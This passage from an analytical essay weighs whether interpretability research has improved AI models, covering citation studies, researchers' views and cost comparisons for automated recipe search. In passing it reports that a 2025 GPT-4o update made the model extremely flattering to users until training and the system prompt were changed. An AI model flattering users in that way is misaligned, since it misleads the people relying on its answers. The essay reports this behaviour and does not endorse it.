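Finally, Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 556 papers, including 456 from outside interpretability that an automated service had marked as highly influenced by one of the field's ten most-cited papers. Over 33 percent of the 456 proposed new methods. Mosbach and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the claim that interpretability doesn't lead to better models. However, their examples include methods for reducing bias that cite datasets for detecting stereotypes, which test what a model outputs. Because they define interpretability so broadly, their result shows that analyzing models helps people invent methods, but not how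 often the useful analysis involved looking inside the models.

Mosbach and colleagues also checked the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability. The service marked 22 as highly influenced by some interpretability work and the other 28 as not highly influenced by any. They conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability but probably isn't driven by it. That seems a little harsh, since 22 out of 50 is a sizeable minority, though a program assigned the labels and nobody asked the researchers who wrote the papers.

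In 2026, Orgad and colleagues, including Mosbach, interpreted the same study more pessimistically, writing that "most citations do not credit changes to training, architecture, or evaluation". The 2024 paper supports this only indirectly. It reports that other researchers cite influential interpretability papers most often as background, less often for methods, and least often to compare results, but it doesn't count how many citations credit a change. The two accounts are compatible, since researchers can value work that affects how they think about models even if it doesn't change what they build.

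Orgad and colleagues blame incentives as well as methods. Journals and conferences accept interpretability papers that demonstrate no application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. In most of machine learning, benchmarks quickly show when a method doesn't help, but interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of submissions had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable. If Orgad and colleagues are right, practical successes are few partly because researchers have seldom tried for them.

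### What researchers conclude from the record

Potts thinks that looking inside networks has done more to improve them than its reputation suggests. Besides the architectures that researchers improved this way, he points to how transformers represent the positions of tokens. Early methods worked badly on long texts, and he says that careful study of what models had learned helped researchers find methods that scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, newer position methods improved training efficiency only slightly. Potts may well be right about this case, though, because those experiments used small models and measured only training efficiency, so they would have missed most of the benefit of being able to read a very long document.

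He is less positive about safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering to its users in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a particular set of weights to find the cause.

This matters to those who want to judge the field by safety alone, among whom Orgad and colleagues list Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) and Nanda and colleagues (2025). They describe Nanda and colleagues' approach as a pragmatic one in which researchers should pick specific problems and test their work on measurable stand-ins, instead of only trying to reverse-engineer a network. On this view, a full account of how a network encodes its knowledge is not worth pursuing for its own sake, even for people who care little about building better models.

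According to Orgad and colleagues, David Bau (2025) defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. If he is right, a low success rate so far is weak evidence about the future. But one could make the same argument for almost any young field, and it gives a builder no reason to expect a benefit soon.

Others share Segerie's fear that interpretability could speed up AI. The fear presupposes that understanding networks helps people build them, so it is surprising that some people who doubt how much interpretability has achieved also hold it. The published record might also omit some improvements, because researchers who share the fear have a reason not to publish those they find.

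### Insight when trials are cheap

AI systems can now propose and test training recipes with little human help. This could make insight less valuable, since a builder who can try everything doesn't need to know what to try. It could also make insight more valuable. Suppose one random change in 100 improves a model, and some insight raises that rate to one in 20. The table shows the results at two prices per trial.

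| | $1,000 per trial | $100 per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of one improvement, without insight | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected cost of one improvement, with insight | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Improvements for $1 million, without insight | 10 | 100 |
| Improvements for $1 million, with insight | 50 | 500 |

If a builder wants a single improvement, insight saves $80,000 when trials are expensive and $8,000 when they are cheap. If the builder spends a fixed budget instead, insight yields 40 extra improvements when trials are expensive and 400 when they are cheap. AI companies compete to get ahead, so they are probably more like the builder with a fixed budget, at least until good changes become hard to find.

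*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much informed proposals are worth. A language model proposed recipes for the later stages of training, and a statistical procedure chose which to run. For comparison, the researchers drew proposals at random from the same range of options, with the same computation. These are the final benchmark scores for two base models:

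| Source of the proposals | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with organized summaries of earlier trials | 45.3 | 53.8 |
| Random choice | 44.0 | 50.2 |
| Language model with the complete raw record of earlier trials | 43.4 | 48.2 |

Informed proposals helped only when the information was well organized. Given the raw record, the language model did worse than random choice. Random choice was also partly guided, because people had designed the range of options and the statistical procedure still picked the most promising ones.

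Other projects supply more of the knowledge in advance. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a library of 40 reviewed cards. Each card gives a possible change to the recipe, a hypothesis about why it should work, its expected effects and the supporting evidence. The cards cover knowledge about architecture, optimization and objectives, not about what trained weights contain. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a system called Qiushi Engine compared ways of processing text and designing models, and full evaluations determined which combinations to keep. Analysis of mechanisms came later and built on those experiments.

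Machines aren't yet cheap substitutes for people on every task. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied a public contest to train a small GPT as fast as possible. It estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary runs, METR spent over $10,000 on AI agents and estimated their "expenditure horizon", its measure for comparing agents with human effort, at between $0 and $3,000.

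Small-scale trials take little compute, but their results can mislead. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite danger, that a change as important as the transformer may look modest in a small test, so a program that keeps only the best performers would discard it. Knowing why a change works could help a builder predict whether it will still work in a model a thousand times larger, where repeated trials are impractical.

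Data should be easier to improve through automated search. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training text are the kind automated researchers could find just by training models on different selections of text and comparing the models. If better text has been the larger source of progress, automation may give the biggest speedup to the part of the work that has depended least on understanding networks.
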